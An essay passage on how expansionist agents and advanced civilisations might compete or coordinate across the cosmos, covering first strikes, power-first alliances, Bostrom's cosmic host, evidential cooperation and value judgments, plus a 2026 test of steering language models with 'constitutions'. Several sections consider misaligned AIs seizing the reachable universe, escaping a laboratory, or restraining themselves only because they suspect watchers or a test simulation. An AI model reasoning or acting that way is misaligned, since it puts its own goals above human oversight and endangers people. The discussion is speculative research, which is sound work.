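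Free riding makes joint action harder still. Suppose an expander would take three galaxies from each of ten members if left alone, and destroying it early would use up resources worth ten galaxies. Together, the members would use ten galaxies' worth of resources to save 30 galaxies. But if only one member is close enough to act in time, it would use ten to save its own three, so it needs the others to replace most of what it uses. They are too far away to send resources before the fight, and once the danger is over they have little reason to send any.

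Members could deal with this beforehand, for example by granting extra unclaimed galaxies to whoever agrees to watch a dangerous region. But the guard might then neglect the watch, and the others wouldn't find out for a very long time. Free riding is less of a problem when members fortify their own galaxies, because each gets most of the benefit of its own work. A coalition is therefore likely to do too little to prevent new expanders, even if all its members defend themselves well.

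### The argument for striking first

According to the Dark Forest argument, named after a 2008 novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin, a civilisation's safest policy is to stay hidden and destroy any other that reveals its own position, instead of negotiating. Every civilisation wants to survive, but none can be sure of another's intentions, or of what the other believes about its own. A harmless neighbour may also make a technological leap before anyone can check on it again. Ellery's prisoner's dilemma has a similar structure.

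How reliable would a first strike have to be? Let $h$ be the chance that the neighbour would attack if left alone, and $q$ the chance that a strike destroys it. Suppose that a neighbour who survives a strike always hits back, and that its counterattack is as dangerous as the attack it would otherwise have made. Striking is then safer than waiting only if

$$q > 1 - h$$

If there is a 10 per cent chance that the neighbour is hostile, a first strike has to work more than 90 per cent of the time to be worthwhile. No strike in Millidge's analysis comes close to that success rate against a civilisation that has scattered through its galaxy. Between mature civilisations, a first strike would mainly make an enemy of a neighbour that might otherwise have been peaceful.

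Witnesses make striking even less attractive, because anyone who sees the attack learns that the attacker kills its neighbours. If there is more than a 10 per cent chance that witnesses would destroy the attacker in response, even a strike certain to succeed would be more dangerous than waiting. A coalition could therefore deter attacks without a treaty, since potential attackers would only need to think that somebody might punish them. The delays between galaxies weaken this threat, as they do any other.

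Hiding is also difficult, because waste heat gives away any civilisation that uses the energy of many stars.

The argument is stronger against a young civilisation on a single planet. Such a civilisation is an easy target for anyone in the same galaxy, and a powerful neighbour may fear what the young civilisation could create by accident more than what it intends. If young civilisations often lose control of an AI that then expands without limit, $h$ could be high even for peaceful ones. A neighbour that placed no value on the victims might then sterilise every promising planet in reach, but one that did value them could send advice instead. A message reaches the planet sooner than any projectile, takes far fewer resources, and might reduce the chance of an accident. But it also reveals the sender, so anyone who accepts the Dark Forest argument will be afraid to send it.

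### An alliance that gathers power first

If selfish agents grow faster than kind ones, a coalition of kind ones might have to put growth first for a while. A contributor to an online debate about cooperation between AIs has proposed such an alliance. It would concentrate on power and growth at first and leave beautiful things for later. Its members' original civilisations would live in small protected islands that used a negligible share of the alliance's resources. When the alliance met a cooperative civilisation, the two would share knowledge and resources. It would give a weak civilisation its own island, upgrade that civilisation's AIs and merge them into the common effort. Members would monitor one another so that none came to dominate.

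The proposal's author thinks such an alliance could match a selfish agent because it would use much the same methods, but without destroying the civilisation that created it or any other. The author accepts that keeping members equal and in communication is a disadvantage, and that it isn't obvious whether a completely selfish agent would win.

This is close to Christiano's strategy-stealing and is attractive for the same reason. The islands use very few resources, and probes can carry instructions to begin on their real goals later. But the alliance could be putting power first for an extremely long time. Expansion into new galaxies can continue for billions of years, and if the alliance waits until no rival is left, it may never have a clear reason to stop.

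During that time, the members that devoted the fewest resources to their islands and to watching one another would grow slightly faster than the rest. Monitoring is supposed to prevent this, but it works only as fast as light, and members in distant galaxies eventually lose contact. The alliance would also be training its AIs to pursue growth above everything else. If the alliance came to value growth for its own sake, as the agent in Langosco's experiment came to value keys while learning to open chests, it would become a pure expander with no use for its islands.

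A civilisation invited to join the alliance might see little difference between it and a pure expander, even at the start. A powerful stranger would be offering it a small reserve while taking over its AIs and the space it might have grown into. The offer would be more believable if the civilisation could refuse and keep its galaxy, because the alliance would then be giving up something a pure expander would want.

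An alliance may not have to copy selfish agents as closely as the proposal assumes. If Sandberg is right that fast expansion between galaxies takes few resources, an alliance that starts far from its rivals could expand at close to the maximum speed and still use nearly all its resources for other purposes. The case for putting power first is stronger within one galaxy, where short delays at each star add up and a rival may be close enough to attack. Even there, the alliance could set an end date for this policy and build that date into every probe before launch, while its members were still close enough to inspect one another's work.

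## Coordination between civilisations that never meet

Every alliance described so far depends on signals, which cannot travel faster than light. Some philosophers think civilisations could also coordinate without exchanging anything, by working out what others like them would do. Their partners could then be anywhere, including far outside the reachable universe.

### The cosmic host

Bostrom uses the term "cosmic host" for the entity or entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. Its members might be galaxy-spanning civilisations, superintelligences, beings who run our world as a simulation, or gods. He argues that we should take this host into account when we build AI.

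The first step in Bostrom's argument is that a host probably exists. If we live in a simulation, somebody is running it. If space is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Some theories in physics also predict a vast number of other universes. The argument doesn't rely on aliens nearby, and Bostrom thinks it "arguably not even likely" that the observable universe contains any.

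Bostrom argues that members of the host could influence places they can't reach. Suppose a member controls a region that a distant agent cares about, and decides what to do there by predicting how that agent behaves. If the agent realises this, it has a reason to behave as the member would like, even though nothing passes between them. The member might want this because it cares about whoever lives near the agent, or because a third party is making predictions about the same agent.

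If many members influence one another in this way, they may come to share cosmic norms, rules of conduct that they uphold among themselves and expect of newcomers. Bostrom describes two ways this could happen. Advanced societies might develop similar values once they can redesign themselves and consult AI advisers, or they might keep different values and still settle on common rules, through contact or by predicting one another. Even enemies might want such rules, just as two countries at war may both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to stop them.

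Bostrom thinks we would have practical and moral reasons to respect these norms. The practical reason is that the host might treat us, or things we care about, according to how we behave. To illustrate the moral reason, he compares us to a traveller in a sleeping compartment whose companions have all asked to keep the window open. The traveller should respect their wish, even if he is strong enough to close the window. The host's members may also understand morality better than we do, as they presumably understand most things better.

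He therefore thinks that any superintelligence we build should be a good cosmic citizen. It would respect the norms and contribute to the welfare of others, and might keep some resources for its own purposes. The host may even want us to build one, because humans can do very little beyond the surface of one planet and don't know the norms. A superintelligence fully aligned with the host would switch itself off if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist.

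Bostrom suggests that a new AI's cooperativeness may matter more to the host than its goals. A paperclip maximiser that respects borders and keeps agreements could be a useful trading partner, while an AI that forced kinder goals on everybody might be worse to live beside. He thinks cooperativeness depends partly on how the AI makes decisions and partly on how satiable its goals are.

This doesn't guarantee that the norms would restrain expansion. Bostrom leaves open how much each member's preferences count, and his possibilities include one vote per civilisation and one vote per joule of free energy. In the earlier example, 999 civilisations have one galaxy each and a single expander has a million. One vote per civilisation gives those that stayed in their own galaxies 99.9 per cent of the votes, while one vote per joule gives the expander 99.9 per cent. In the second case, the norms might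 favour whatever it did to expand. Bostrom adds that newcomers shouldn't insist on whichever scheme seems fairest to them.

### Helping strangers as evidence

The best-developed account of how agents might coordinate without contact is evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) combines Douglas Hofstadter's idea of "superrationality" with the claim that the universe is probably large enough to contain many agents who reason alike. Under superrationality, you should cooperate with someone who reasons as you do, because your choice to cooperate is evidence that they will too.

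Suppose two agents can each help the other. Helping costs the helper 1 and gives the other 3, and neither will ever learn what the other did. If both help, each gains 2. If neither does, each gets nothing. Let $p_1$ be the probability you assign to the other's helping if you help, and $p_0$ the probability if you don't. You can expect to do better by helping if

$$3p_1 - 1 > 3p_0, \quad\text{or}\quad p_1 - p_0 > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

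Suppose you lose 1 by helping and gain 3 if the other party helps you. Whether you should help depends on how much your helping raises the probability that they help. With an exact copy of yourself, the probability rises from near 0 to near 1, so you should help. If it rises from 20 to 60 per cent, you can expect 0.8 from helping and 0.6 from refusing, so helping is still better. If it rises only from 40 to 60 per cent, you can expect 0.8 from helping and 1.2 from refusing, so refusing is better. If a stranger is 90 per cent likely to help whatever you do, you have no reason to help.

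A civilisation can have reason to help another that cannot repay it. Suppose civilisation A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. If all three reason alike, A's decision to help B is evidence that C will help A.

The one-third threshold applies to a single partner. With many partners, a much weaker link is enough, as *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred, 2024) shows with an example. Of a million agents, 10,000 share your values. Each agent can either put $1 towards its own values or produce $3 and divide it equally among everyone's. Your choice makes each agent who shares your values 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose the same way, and each of the others 0.1 points more likely.

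If you keep your dollar, you can expect about 20 more agents with your values to keep theirs, so about $21 goes towards your values. If you share, you can expect about 1,010 more agents to share. Each of them puts three cents towards your values, which adds up to about $30. Sharing is therefore better, even though you have hardly any influence over any one agent. The result depends on the ratio of your influence over agents with different values to your influence over those who share yours. In this example, sharing stops being worthwhile if that ratio falls below about a third.

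Nobody knows whether enough agents exist. Measurements show that space is very nearly flat, and if it is exactly flat and has the simplest possible shape, it is infinite. One reader of Chi and Aldred objected that no measurement could distinguish an infinite universe from a very large finite one. But the argument needs only a great many agents, and a large finite universe could contain them.

Partners also have to know what would benefit one another. Humans can't work out an unknown civilisation's values in detail, but some guesses seem reasonable. Most agents who think about evidential cooperation probably want more resources and more opportunities to trade, and are more likely to care about suffering than about customs peculiar to Earth.

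Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, estimates how much difference all this should make. Let $f$ be how much we already care about benefits to a random civilisation's values, as a share of how much we care about benefits to our own. Let $a$ be our average influence over civilisations that share our values, and $b$ our average influence over those that don't. Evidential cooperation then multiplies the importance of helping a random civilisation by

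$$1 + \frac{1-f}{f}\cdot\frac{b}{a}$$

Finnveden guesses that $f$ is 18 per cent and that $b$ is a third of $a$. Helping then becomes about 2.5 times as important, so a benefit to a random civilisation counts for about 45 per cent as much as the same benefit to our own. He calls these guesses terrible and expects that more thought would put the multiplier between 1.5 and 10. The increase is smaller for anyone who already cares a lot about distant civilisations.

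### What causal decision theorists answer

All these calculations treat your choice as evidence about what people you can't affect will do. Evidential decision theory accepts this, because it recommends the act you would be most pleased to learn you had chosen. Functional decision theory often reaches the same result by treating your choice as the output of a procedure that other agents may also be running, so you in effect choose for every agent running it.

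Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. In the two-agent case, helping lowers your payoff by 1 and has no effect on what the other agent does, so you do better by refusing, whatever it does. In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis applied this reasoning to a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike. Causal theorists say that supporters of evidential cooperation confuse good news with good results. Suppose one gene causes both a love of coffee and heart disease. Refusing a cup might be evidence that you lack the gene, but it wouldn't lower your risk of heart disease.

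Supporters reply that two identical computer programs that help each other get 2 each, while two that follow causal theory get nothing. A causal theorist can accept this and say that the first pair were lucky to have helpful partners, since each would have got 3 by refusing while the other helped. Philosophers have argued over such cases for decades without settling them. Evidential cooperation gives anyone who accepts causal theory little reason to change their mind, unless a real causal link connects them with the distant agents.

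Knowledge can also weaken the case for cooperation. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden points out that people who follow evidential decision theory can influence only what they haven't yet learned. Once you know that a distant civilisation has helped, your own choice no longer gives you any evidence about whether it did. A superintelligence that could predict other civilisations very accurately might therefore have less reason to cooperate than we do. It could avoid this by following an "updateless" decision theory, which means choosing a policy as if it were still ignorant and keeping to it after learning more. But an AI would need some other reason to adopt such a policy if it already knew that it would do better by breaking it.

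Few people work on these questions. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists papers on evidential cooperation from 2017 to 2025, but says the subject isn't currently one of the organisation's research priorities.

### Five assumptions behind cosmic norms

Bostrom's argument needs more than a defensible decision theory. It depends on at least five assumptions, each of which relies on the ones before it:

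1. Advanced civilisations and AIs are rational in a way that lets others predict them.
2. At least some of them can coordinate on a very large scale.
3. They have stable preferences about what happens far away.
4. Some of those preferences give us a moral or practical reason to comply.
5. A superintelligence could find out what those preferences are.

If each of the five assumptions had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but several of the assumptions look less than 80 per cent likely.

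The first may generalise too much from humans. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver argues that evolution doesn't tend to produce intelligence like ours. Octopuses are clever and good at handling objects, but they haven't developed technology such as radio telescopes. Minds that developed in very different conditions might each suit their surroundings but be poor guides to how the others think. The link between their decisions would then be too weak to support cooperation.

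The second assumption fails if one member is much stronger than the rest. A rule that everyone follows only because a superior power imposes it is a command, and although it may be wise to obey, there is less moral reason to. Coordination also fails if civilisations can't make believable commitments over such distances, or if conquering a region is easier than influencing it. Millidge's case for defence dominance suggests that conquest between galaxies is hard, which gives some support to the case for coordination.

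Some civilisations might also have no interest in distant events. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković have suggested that advanced civilisations may be sleeping until the universe is colder and computation more efficient. Such civilisations would guard their own resources and otherwise take little part in any system of norms.

The last assumption is difficult to test because Bostrom says little about what the norms contain. A plausible short list would include accurate beliefs, some concern for every being that can suffer, cooperation with similar agents and caution about irreversible acts. But a thoughtful human philosopher might write the same list without having heard of a cosmic host. A superintelligence might produce a better list, but it couldn't easily check whether anybody in the cosmos followed it.

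### What changes for an expansionist

If evidential cooperation is sound, a paperclip maximiser that wants paperclips everywhere, including in regions it can never reach, can gain from cooperating with distant agents. Finnveden suggests that such an AI might leave humanity a utopia the size of the solar system instead of killing everyone. This would work only if some distant agents cared specifically about preserving civilisations like ours and might respond by making paperclips in their own regions.

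By sparing one planetary system, the AI would give up only about a hundred-billionth of the galaxy. If this made somebody far away more likely to turn 1 per cent of a galaxy into paperclips, it would be worthwhile as long as the probability rose by more than one in a billion.

Trading one whole galaxy for another, however, leaves nobody better off if the AI and its distant partners all have linear goals. They gain from cooperating only where one side values something much more than the other loses by providing it. Cooperation is therefore better at protecting inhabited planets, or preventing torture and wasteful wars, than at limiting territory. The AI would probably still take every empty galaxy it could, since more resources would give it more paperclips and more to offer its partners.

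Finnveden also doubts that the argument works as well with misaligned AIs as with civilisations that evolved. The AIs' minds may differ more from ours, which would make our choices poorer evidence of theirs. But for the argument to apply to an AI's own choices, the AI only needs to resemble other powerful agents with different goals. A paperclip maximiser's decision about whether to spare a weak civilisation might be quite good evidence of what a maximiser of something else would do in the same position.

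Pure expanders are much harder to restrain. One that cares only about its own growth has no stake in events that can't contribute to that growth, so evidential cooperation gives it no reason to stop. In Finnveden's model, the calculation excludes agents with purely local preferences because nothing they decide is comparable to a choice about distant values. A pure expander that wanted growth and consumption everywhere would have a stake in other regions, but distant civilisations would find it as hard to bargain with as neighbouring ones would. An expander that evolution has selected for speed may never consider cooperating.

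Excluding these agents from the arrangement wouldn't penalise them either, because they don't want the help it offers. A reader of the essay *Acausal normalcy* notes that evidential cooperation automatically leaves out those who try to exploit it. This at least saves cooperators from wasting help on them.

Developers might help by building AI that is open to such reasoning, or at least not spiteful or unwilling to compromise. Finnveden also worries that an AI might make rash commitments early to bind itself before others do. He suggests it may be better to keep early systems away from these topics until they and we are more competent. It is hard to tell which changes would help, because an AI that takes distant agents seriously might also take their threats seriously.

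### Fear of older, unseen agents

An AI might also hold back because it suspects that older civilisations are watching and would punish it. Its own actions would cause the punishment, so a causal decision theorist could accept this reasoning, and the AI doesn't need to be similar to the watchers.

How well this works depends mainly on the AI's goals, and the agents it deters most easily are those that were least dangerous to begin with. The threat of destruction gives an AI the same choice as the earlier gamble, between one galaxy for certain and a chance of many more. If 4.1 billion galaxies are within reach, the satiable agent from that example would stay at home if it thought punishment more likely than not. An agent with linear goals would expand even with a one-in-a-billion chance of escaping punishment, because it would get about four galaxies on average instead of one. A pure expander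 also has something to lose if watchers destroy it, but it would probably accept similar odds.

*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes sending messages to distant stars, including some in Andromeda. One proposed advantage is that a misaligned AI would have to wait for light to make the round trip, about five million years for Andromeda, before it could conclude that nobody else exists. A patient AI without rivals would lose little by waiting, since the reachable universe would shrink by only about 0.1 per cent in volume in that time. But it could also launch its probes first and listen for a reply afterwards. If no reply came, it still couldn't rule out watchers who preferred to stay hidden.

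*Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* describes a related scheme that relies on civilisations an expanding AI will meet much later, some of which don't exist yet. It concedes that the effect would be weaker if such civilisations are sparse, depending on how much the AI cares about the distant future. By Hanson and colleagues' estimates, the first meeting is probably at least 200 million years away, too far off to matter to any but the most patient AI.

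An AI might also suspect that it is in a simulation built to test its behaviour, and that uncertainty could restrain it. But the AI would have to be capable enough to threaten a galaxy and still unable to tell whether its world is real, and it may not stay in that position for long.

Watchers who wanted to deter expansion would do better to announce themselves, since a threat can't influence an agent that never thinks of it. Their silence suggests that they don't exist, can't reach us, or have some other purpose. Even an AI that feared them might not hold back. If it thought they would attack any newcomer they noticed, it might hide, or expand as fast as possible to try to become too large to destroy.

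### Tests on language models

In early 2026, the project *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* tested whether written instructions could make language models favour cosmic norms. Six AI delegates proposed changes to a set of principles modelled on those that the AI company Anthropic had published for its models. Five of the delegates each represented a human moral tradition, such as Kantian or virtue ethics, and the sixth represented the cosmic host.

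In *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, another model then combined the proposals into two "constitutions", one with 10 per cent confidence that a cosmic host exists and one with 90 per cent. The models under test read 30 invented scenarios drawn from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each, they had to choose whether to put human welfare, the reduction of suffering or the host's preferences first. The experiment compared the answers they gave with and without a constitution.

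Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview changed the most among the leading closed models the report describes in detail. It chose the cosmic answer 18 per cent of the time without a constitution. That rose to 35 per cent with the 90 per cent constitution and fell by 15 points with the 10 per cent one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 moved by only 3 points with the 90 per cent constitution. Claude models mostly put human welfare first, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 mostly put suffering first.

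A further constitution left out aliens, simulations and human welfare, and kept only the advice to choose policies that would be good if similar agents everywhere adopted them. It moved Gemini 3 Pro Preview by 25 points, more than the cosmic version had. Gemini may have been responding to the decision theory, but only the cosmic version included an instruction to put preventing severe suffering first. Because of that instruction, several models abandoned the cosmic answer in one scenario, where choosing it meant letting trillions of simulated beings suffer.

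The models also answered questions about Newcomb's problem, a standard test on which evidential and causal decision theory disagree. With the 90 per cent constitution, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's answers moved 29 points towards the evidential view, Claude Opus 4.5's 12 and GPT-5.1's 6. Opus 4.5's answers to the cosmic questions had barely changed, so its shift towards evidential reasoning didn't lead it to put the host first.

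In long conversations, the models were better at criticising the cosmic host than at defending it. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 debated the idea, the copy told to be more sympathetic gave up its position by about the 24th turn. Opus 4.1 also pointed out that deferring to aliens and deferring to the makers of a simulation would require quite different justifications, a difference that Bostrom's single term tends to obscure.

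These results are weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. Most tests ran only three times, and with 30 scenarios, a shift of 3 points is about one changed answer per run. Language models wrote both the scenarios and the constitutions, so the results may partly reflect how one model responds to another's prose. The tested models only read the constitutions and weren't trained on them. A useful check would be to give Gemini a constitution of the same length and style with its reasoning scrambled. If its answers shifted just as far, it was probably responding to the vocabulary.

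## How the verdict depends on what one values

Most people who write about expansionist agents assume that a universe full of pure expanders would be a terrible outcome. Whether they are right depends on what makes a universe good or bad, which we can't learn from physics. Two people could agree about everything such an agent would do and still disagree about whether the outcome would be bad at all.

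### Whether a universe of pure expanders would be worthless

Carlsmith argues that a future shaped by competition might be worthless, because power and goodness are different things. If competition rewards only power, good things survive only as long as they help somebody win. He compares consciousness to holidays in a very demanding job, where staff get just enough time off to stay productive, if they get any. If unconscious machines could do the same work with less energy, they would replace conscious ones. Pleasure, beauty and care for the weak could disappear in the same way, until one efficient design filled every galaxy and nobody was left to enjoy anything. If the most efficient designs suffered, the result would be worse than an empty universe.

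But Carlsmith isn't sure that competition could strip all these things away. Pure expanders have to build spaceships, and those with rivals have to keep getting more intelligent. Any mind that can model itself and the world may be conscious, in which case they would be too. He is less hopeful about pleasure. Good design sometimes produces beauty, as in a gazelle, but he doesn't find missiles very beautiful. Equals benefit from cooperating, but that gives them no reason to be kind to the weak. Pure expanders might also keep adapting to one another, which would produce something more like a changing ecosystem than an endless supply of paperclips. Carlsmith suggests that we might feel about such a universe roughly as we feel about nature today. He has come to regret the word "locusts", since it makes people think of pests before they have considered what these agents would be like.

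*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) gives another reason to expect cooperation between very advanced AIs. An agent that gains little from using more resources loses little by trading them or giving them away. This argument applies much better to agents with satiable goals than to pure expanders.

The case for intelligence also depends on competition. Someone in Carlsmith's audience suggested that a superintelligence could release a mindless replicator in each galaxy it reached. Carlsmith answered that simple replicators would do badly against clever rivals or new problems. In empty space they would face neither, so an expander that met no resistance might leave behind a universe with hardly any minds in it. *What can we say about the cosmic host* describes a related suggestion by Ćirković, that consciousness and intelligence help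 a species deal with surprises and may fade once it has fully adapted to its surroundings. This could also apply to a replicator that had already settled many galaxies, since it would meet few surprises.

Even if pure expanders got as much happiness out of each calculation as a careful civilisation would, they would still burn their resources almost at once. By Sandberg's estimate, that could lose nearly all the value the matter would have had in the far future. Anyone who wants as much happiness as possible over the whole future would regard that as a near-total loss, whether or not the expanders were conscious.

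### People who welcome growth for its own sake

The British philosopher Nick Land would reject the idea that a mind devoted to its own growth lacks a proper purpose. He argues that an intelligence that works to make itself more intelligent will outcompete one that serves any other goal. On this view, the orthogonality thesis is mistaken, because minds that keep improving all tend to pursue more intelligence. Land thinks capitalism is already heading in that direction, and he sees no reason why human purposes should hold it back.

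Effective accelerationists, whose movement formed online in 2022 around the physicist Guillaume Verdon, are more optimistic. They argue that the laws of thermodynamics favour systems that get better at capturing and using energy, and that life, markets and AI all continue this process. They want civilisation to climb the Kardashev scale and have no special loyalty to biological bodies. But many expect growth to spread consciousness and improve people's lives. A pure expander that filled the universe with unconscious machinery would bring growth without those benefits.

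Selection can explain why something spreads without showing that its spread is good. The Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin tried to connect the two by treating evolution as progress towards a divine "Omega Point", in which power and goodness unite. If true, that would answer Carlsmith's worry, but it assumes the connection between power and goodness that Carlsmith doubts. Even people who value intelligence for its own sake might object to an agent that burns a galaxy to travel 1 per cent faster, because a slower one could do far more thinking with the same matter.

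### Happiness and suffering

Invented numbers can illustrate the contrast between happiness and suffering. Suppose a careful civilisation would produce 99 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, while unconscious pure expanders would produce neither. Suppose also that conscious pure expanders, caught in constant competition, would produce 5 units of happiness and 10 of suffering.

Someone who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering gives these futures scores of 98, 0 and −5. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering gives them −1, 0 and −10, and so prefers the unconscious expanders to the flourishing civilisation. There are also positions in between. If each unit of suffering counts $k$ times as much as a unit of happiness, the careful civilisation scores

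$$99 - k$$

and remains the best option until $k$ passes 99. If it instead produced 60 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, $k$ would only have to exceed 1.5 for the empty universe to be better. How bad unconscious expanders seem to people who give priority to suffering therefore depends a great deal on how well they expect the alternative to go. Conscious, suffering expanders would horrify them, though the faster such agents burned through their resources, the sooner the suffering would end.

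### Leaving the cosmos alone, or filling it with life

In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) imagine a genie that can rearrange the reachable universe in any way physics allows but can't do its own moral reasoning. People could ask it to turn everything into whatever has the greatest moral value, but "everything" would include them. Evolution shaped humans to reproduce, so they are unlikely to be the most morally valuable use of matter, and the genie would probably replace them.

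Baum and Owe propose preserving the Earth and some of its surroundings, and optimising the rest. Both sides would give up very little. Even if the preserve were the entire Milky Way, it would take up only one of the 4.1 billion galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes could reach. The preserve also protects against mistakes. If people asked for happiness and the AI filled the rest of the universe with smiley faces, the Earth would still have people and animals on it. Baum and Owe also suggest preserves around any other inhabited planets.

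Some environmental philosophers would refuse to make any wish, because they value natural processes even where nothing is alive and think it parochial to impose values from Earth on other worlds. For them, a pure expander does much the same harm as a civilisation that fills the galaxies with happy people. Baum and Owe are sceptical. They argue that hardly anyone would want to turn the Earth into another dead planet, so turning dead planets into Earths seems clearly good. Someone who values untouched nature could reply that both changes destroy something of value, and that turning the Earth into a dead planet just destroys more.

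Concern for nature can also be a reason to favour expansion. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), Owe's *Greening the universe* argues for spreading ecological flourishing across the cosmos. Preservationists would oppose this kind of expansion, though both they and Owe have reason to fear an agent that consumes living worlds.

People who value variety might judge a universe of pure expanders less harshly if it were a changing ecosystem rather than one design repeated everywhere. If they value variety of experience, the ecosystem would also have to be conscious. They might also object to some of the remedies. An alliance that merged every civilisation's AIs into a common effort could protect a great many lives but make the universe more uniform. Baum and Owe return to the subject in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2024). *What can we say about the cosmic host*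 reports their conclusion that diversity has some claim to be valuable in itself, but that other values often outweigh it.

### Concern for one's own people

Many people care mainly about their family, their country or humanity, and much less about whoever might live in other galaxies. Whether they should fear an expansionist agent depends on where it starts and what it spares. An AI that escapes from a laboratory on Earth could kill everyone they love. If the agent starts a billion light-years away and can't arrive for hundreds of millions of years, someone whose concern stops with their great-grandchildren loses nothing.

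The two ways of judging differ most over an AI that takes the rest of the universe but keeps humans alive. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this to people conserving giant pandas. If the AI took power from humanity and created a future of almost no value, the essay would still count that as an existential catastrophe. People who only wanted their families to be safe and comfortable might accept that outcome.

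Bostrom objects to caring only about humans and other life on Earth, which he compares to individual selfishness. Baum and Owe also think it wrong to favour a species merely because it is that species, but they still want to preserve the Earth, partly because they doubt that morality can fairly ask people to bring about the deaths of everyone they know. That reason doesn't depend on humans being superior, and any other civilisation could give it for preserving its own planet.

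### If somebody else would settle the space anyway

The comparison so far is between a universe of pure expanders and one that humanity uses well. But if humanity never leaves home, other civilisations may settle the galaxies it would have settled. In that case, the loss is only the difference in value between what they would do with that space and what our descendants would have done with it.

Suppose that our descendants would have taken $R$ galaxies and made each of them worth $v$. If others recover a share $r$ of those galaxies and make each worth $a$, the loss is

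$$L = R\,(v - r\,a)$$

In *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* (2025), Riché estimates $r$ at 84 per cent or more, or 64 per cent on more conservative assumptions. If $r$ is 84 per cent and the others use the galaxies as well as our descendants would have, 16 per cent of the value is lost. The loss rises to 58 per cent if they do half as well, and to 100 per cent if what they make is worthless. If they do 1.5 times as well, the total value is higher without us.

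The estimate uses evidential decision theory, and Riché counts what your exact copies elsewhere do as well as what you do. An invented example shows why this matters. Two kinds of universe are equally likely. In the empty kind, our descendants would get 100 galaxies, and nobody would take them in their place. In the crowded kind, they would get only 10, and neighbours would recover 9 of those. If you count only your own effects, others recover an average of 4.5 galaxies out of 55, or about 8 per cent. But if a crowded universe contains 100 copies of you for every one in an empty universe, and you count them all, others recover 900 galaxies out of 1,100, or 82 per cent.

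Riché accepts that the claim is mostly wrong under causal decision theory, which leaves the copies out. The estimate could be too low for a different reason. The Earth will stay habitable for another one or two billion years, and another intelligent species might evolve here if humans died out. That species would help to replace us even if there were no aliens, and a causal decision theorist can accept this argument. The estimate could also be too high, because resources may decay before anybody else arrives to use them.

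How well others would use the space is much harder to estimate. *The Convergent Path to the Stars* starts from a principle of mediocrity, under which we should expect our descendants and other civilisations that settle space to produce similar value if nothing distinguishes them. One of Riché's critics replies that people can try to improve what humanity does with the future but can't influence what aliens do. That is a good reason to work on humanity's values, though it doesn't show that the work will succeed.

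Wiblin asks whether we are better than the average civilisation that might replace us. He thinks the answer depends on our wisdom and moral values, and on whether we can cooperate and avoid tyranny. The average should be weighted by territory, because civilisations that stay at home won't replace anyone. If pure expanders took a tenth of the recovered space and created nothing of value there, while the rest went to civilisations as good as ours, the loss would rise from 16 to 24 per cent.

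Replacement makes an expansionist agent from Earth look much worse than extinction. If humanity dies out, other civilisations can settle the galaxies our descendants would have taken, but a pure expander would take those galaxies first, and others could get them only by conquering it. If $r$ is 84 per cent and the other civilisations are as good as ours, an expander that creates nothing of value and takes exactly what our descendants would have taken does about six times as much damage as extinction. Riché draws this implication in *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards*, on the condition that others would take most of the space and use it about as well as we would.

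None of this would console someone who cares only about their own people, because good strangers living in the same galaxies would not make up for the loss of those people.

### AIs that share a goal

Misaligned AIs would judge these futures by their own standards. A paperclip maximiser would regard a universe of pure expanders as a catastrophe, because it couldn't turn the galaxies they burnt into paperclips.

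A paperclip maximiser might be much happier about another paperclip maximiser than about an AI with a different goal. Bostrom points out that, for all we know, nearly every failed attempt to align an AI might produce the same goal, even in different civilisations. If the cosmic host consists mostly of AIs that arose in this way, they might prefer that our attempt fail too. The new AI would want a great many resources, but it would use them to pursue the goal those AIs already have.

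The host's preference for a failed attempt could be quite weak. If 1,000 galaxies are at stake and every member of the host wants paperclips, a failed attempt gives them 1,000 galaxies of paperclips. Human goals seem satiable, so a successful attempt might produce an AI that kept one galaxy for humans and traded away the others for little in return, which would leave the host with nearly 999.

If failures instead produce several competing goals, Bostrom suggests that the host may want us to succeed. Suppose there are ten equally common goals. Each group in the host has a one-in-ten chance that the new AI shares its goal, so it can expect 100 galaxies on average from a failure. It would get 99.9 if a human-aligned AI divided 999 galaxies equally between the ten groups. The failure is very slightly better if it causes no conflict, but if fighting destroyed just 1 per cent of the galaxies, each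 group would do better with the human-aligned AI.

A shared goal helps only if the AIs want the same outcome no matter who brings it about. Pure expanders, for example, would welcome a newcomer like themselves only if they valued others' growth as well as their own.

This is awkward for Bostrom's suggestion that cosmic norms might be part of what makes acts right or wrong. A host of paperclip maximisers could agree on norms that favour paperclips, and it is hard to believe that their agreement would make paperclips good. Bostrom partly allows for this by also considering idealised versions of the norms, but people and paperclip maximisers would probably disagree about what counts as an improvement.

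### Whether moral truth would end the conflict

If there are moral facts, advanced civilisations might all discover them and want the same future. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill say it is unlikely that most people with power will come to agree on the correct view and also care enough to act on it.

People with very different moral views agree today that health and wealth are valuable, but largely because these are useful for almost any kind of good life. Advanced technology would let people pursue their ideals much further. Someone who valued only pleasure might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left, and someone who valued satisfied preferences would see little point in that. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk in which two people set out from the same spot in different directions.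 After ten metres they are still close together, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart.

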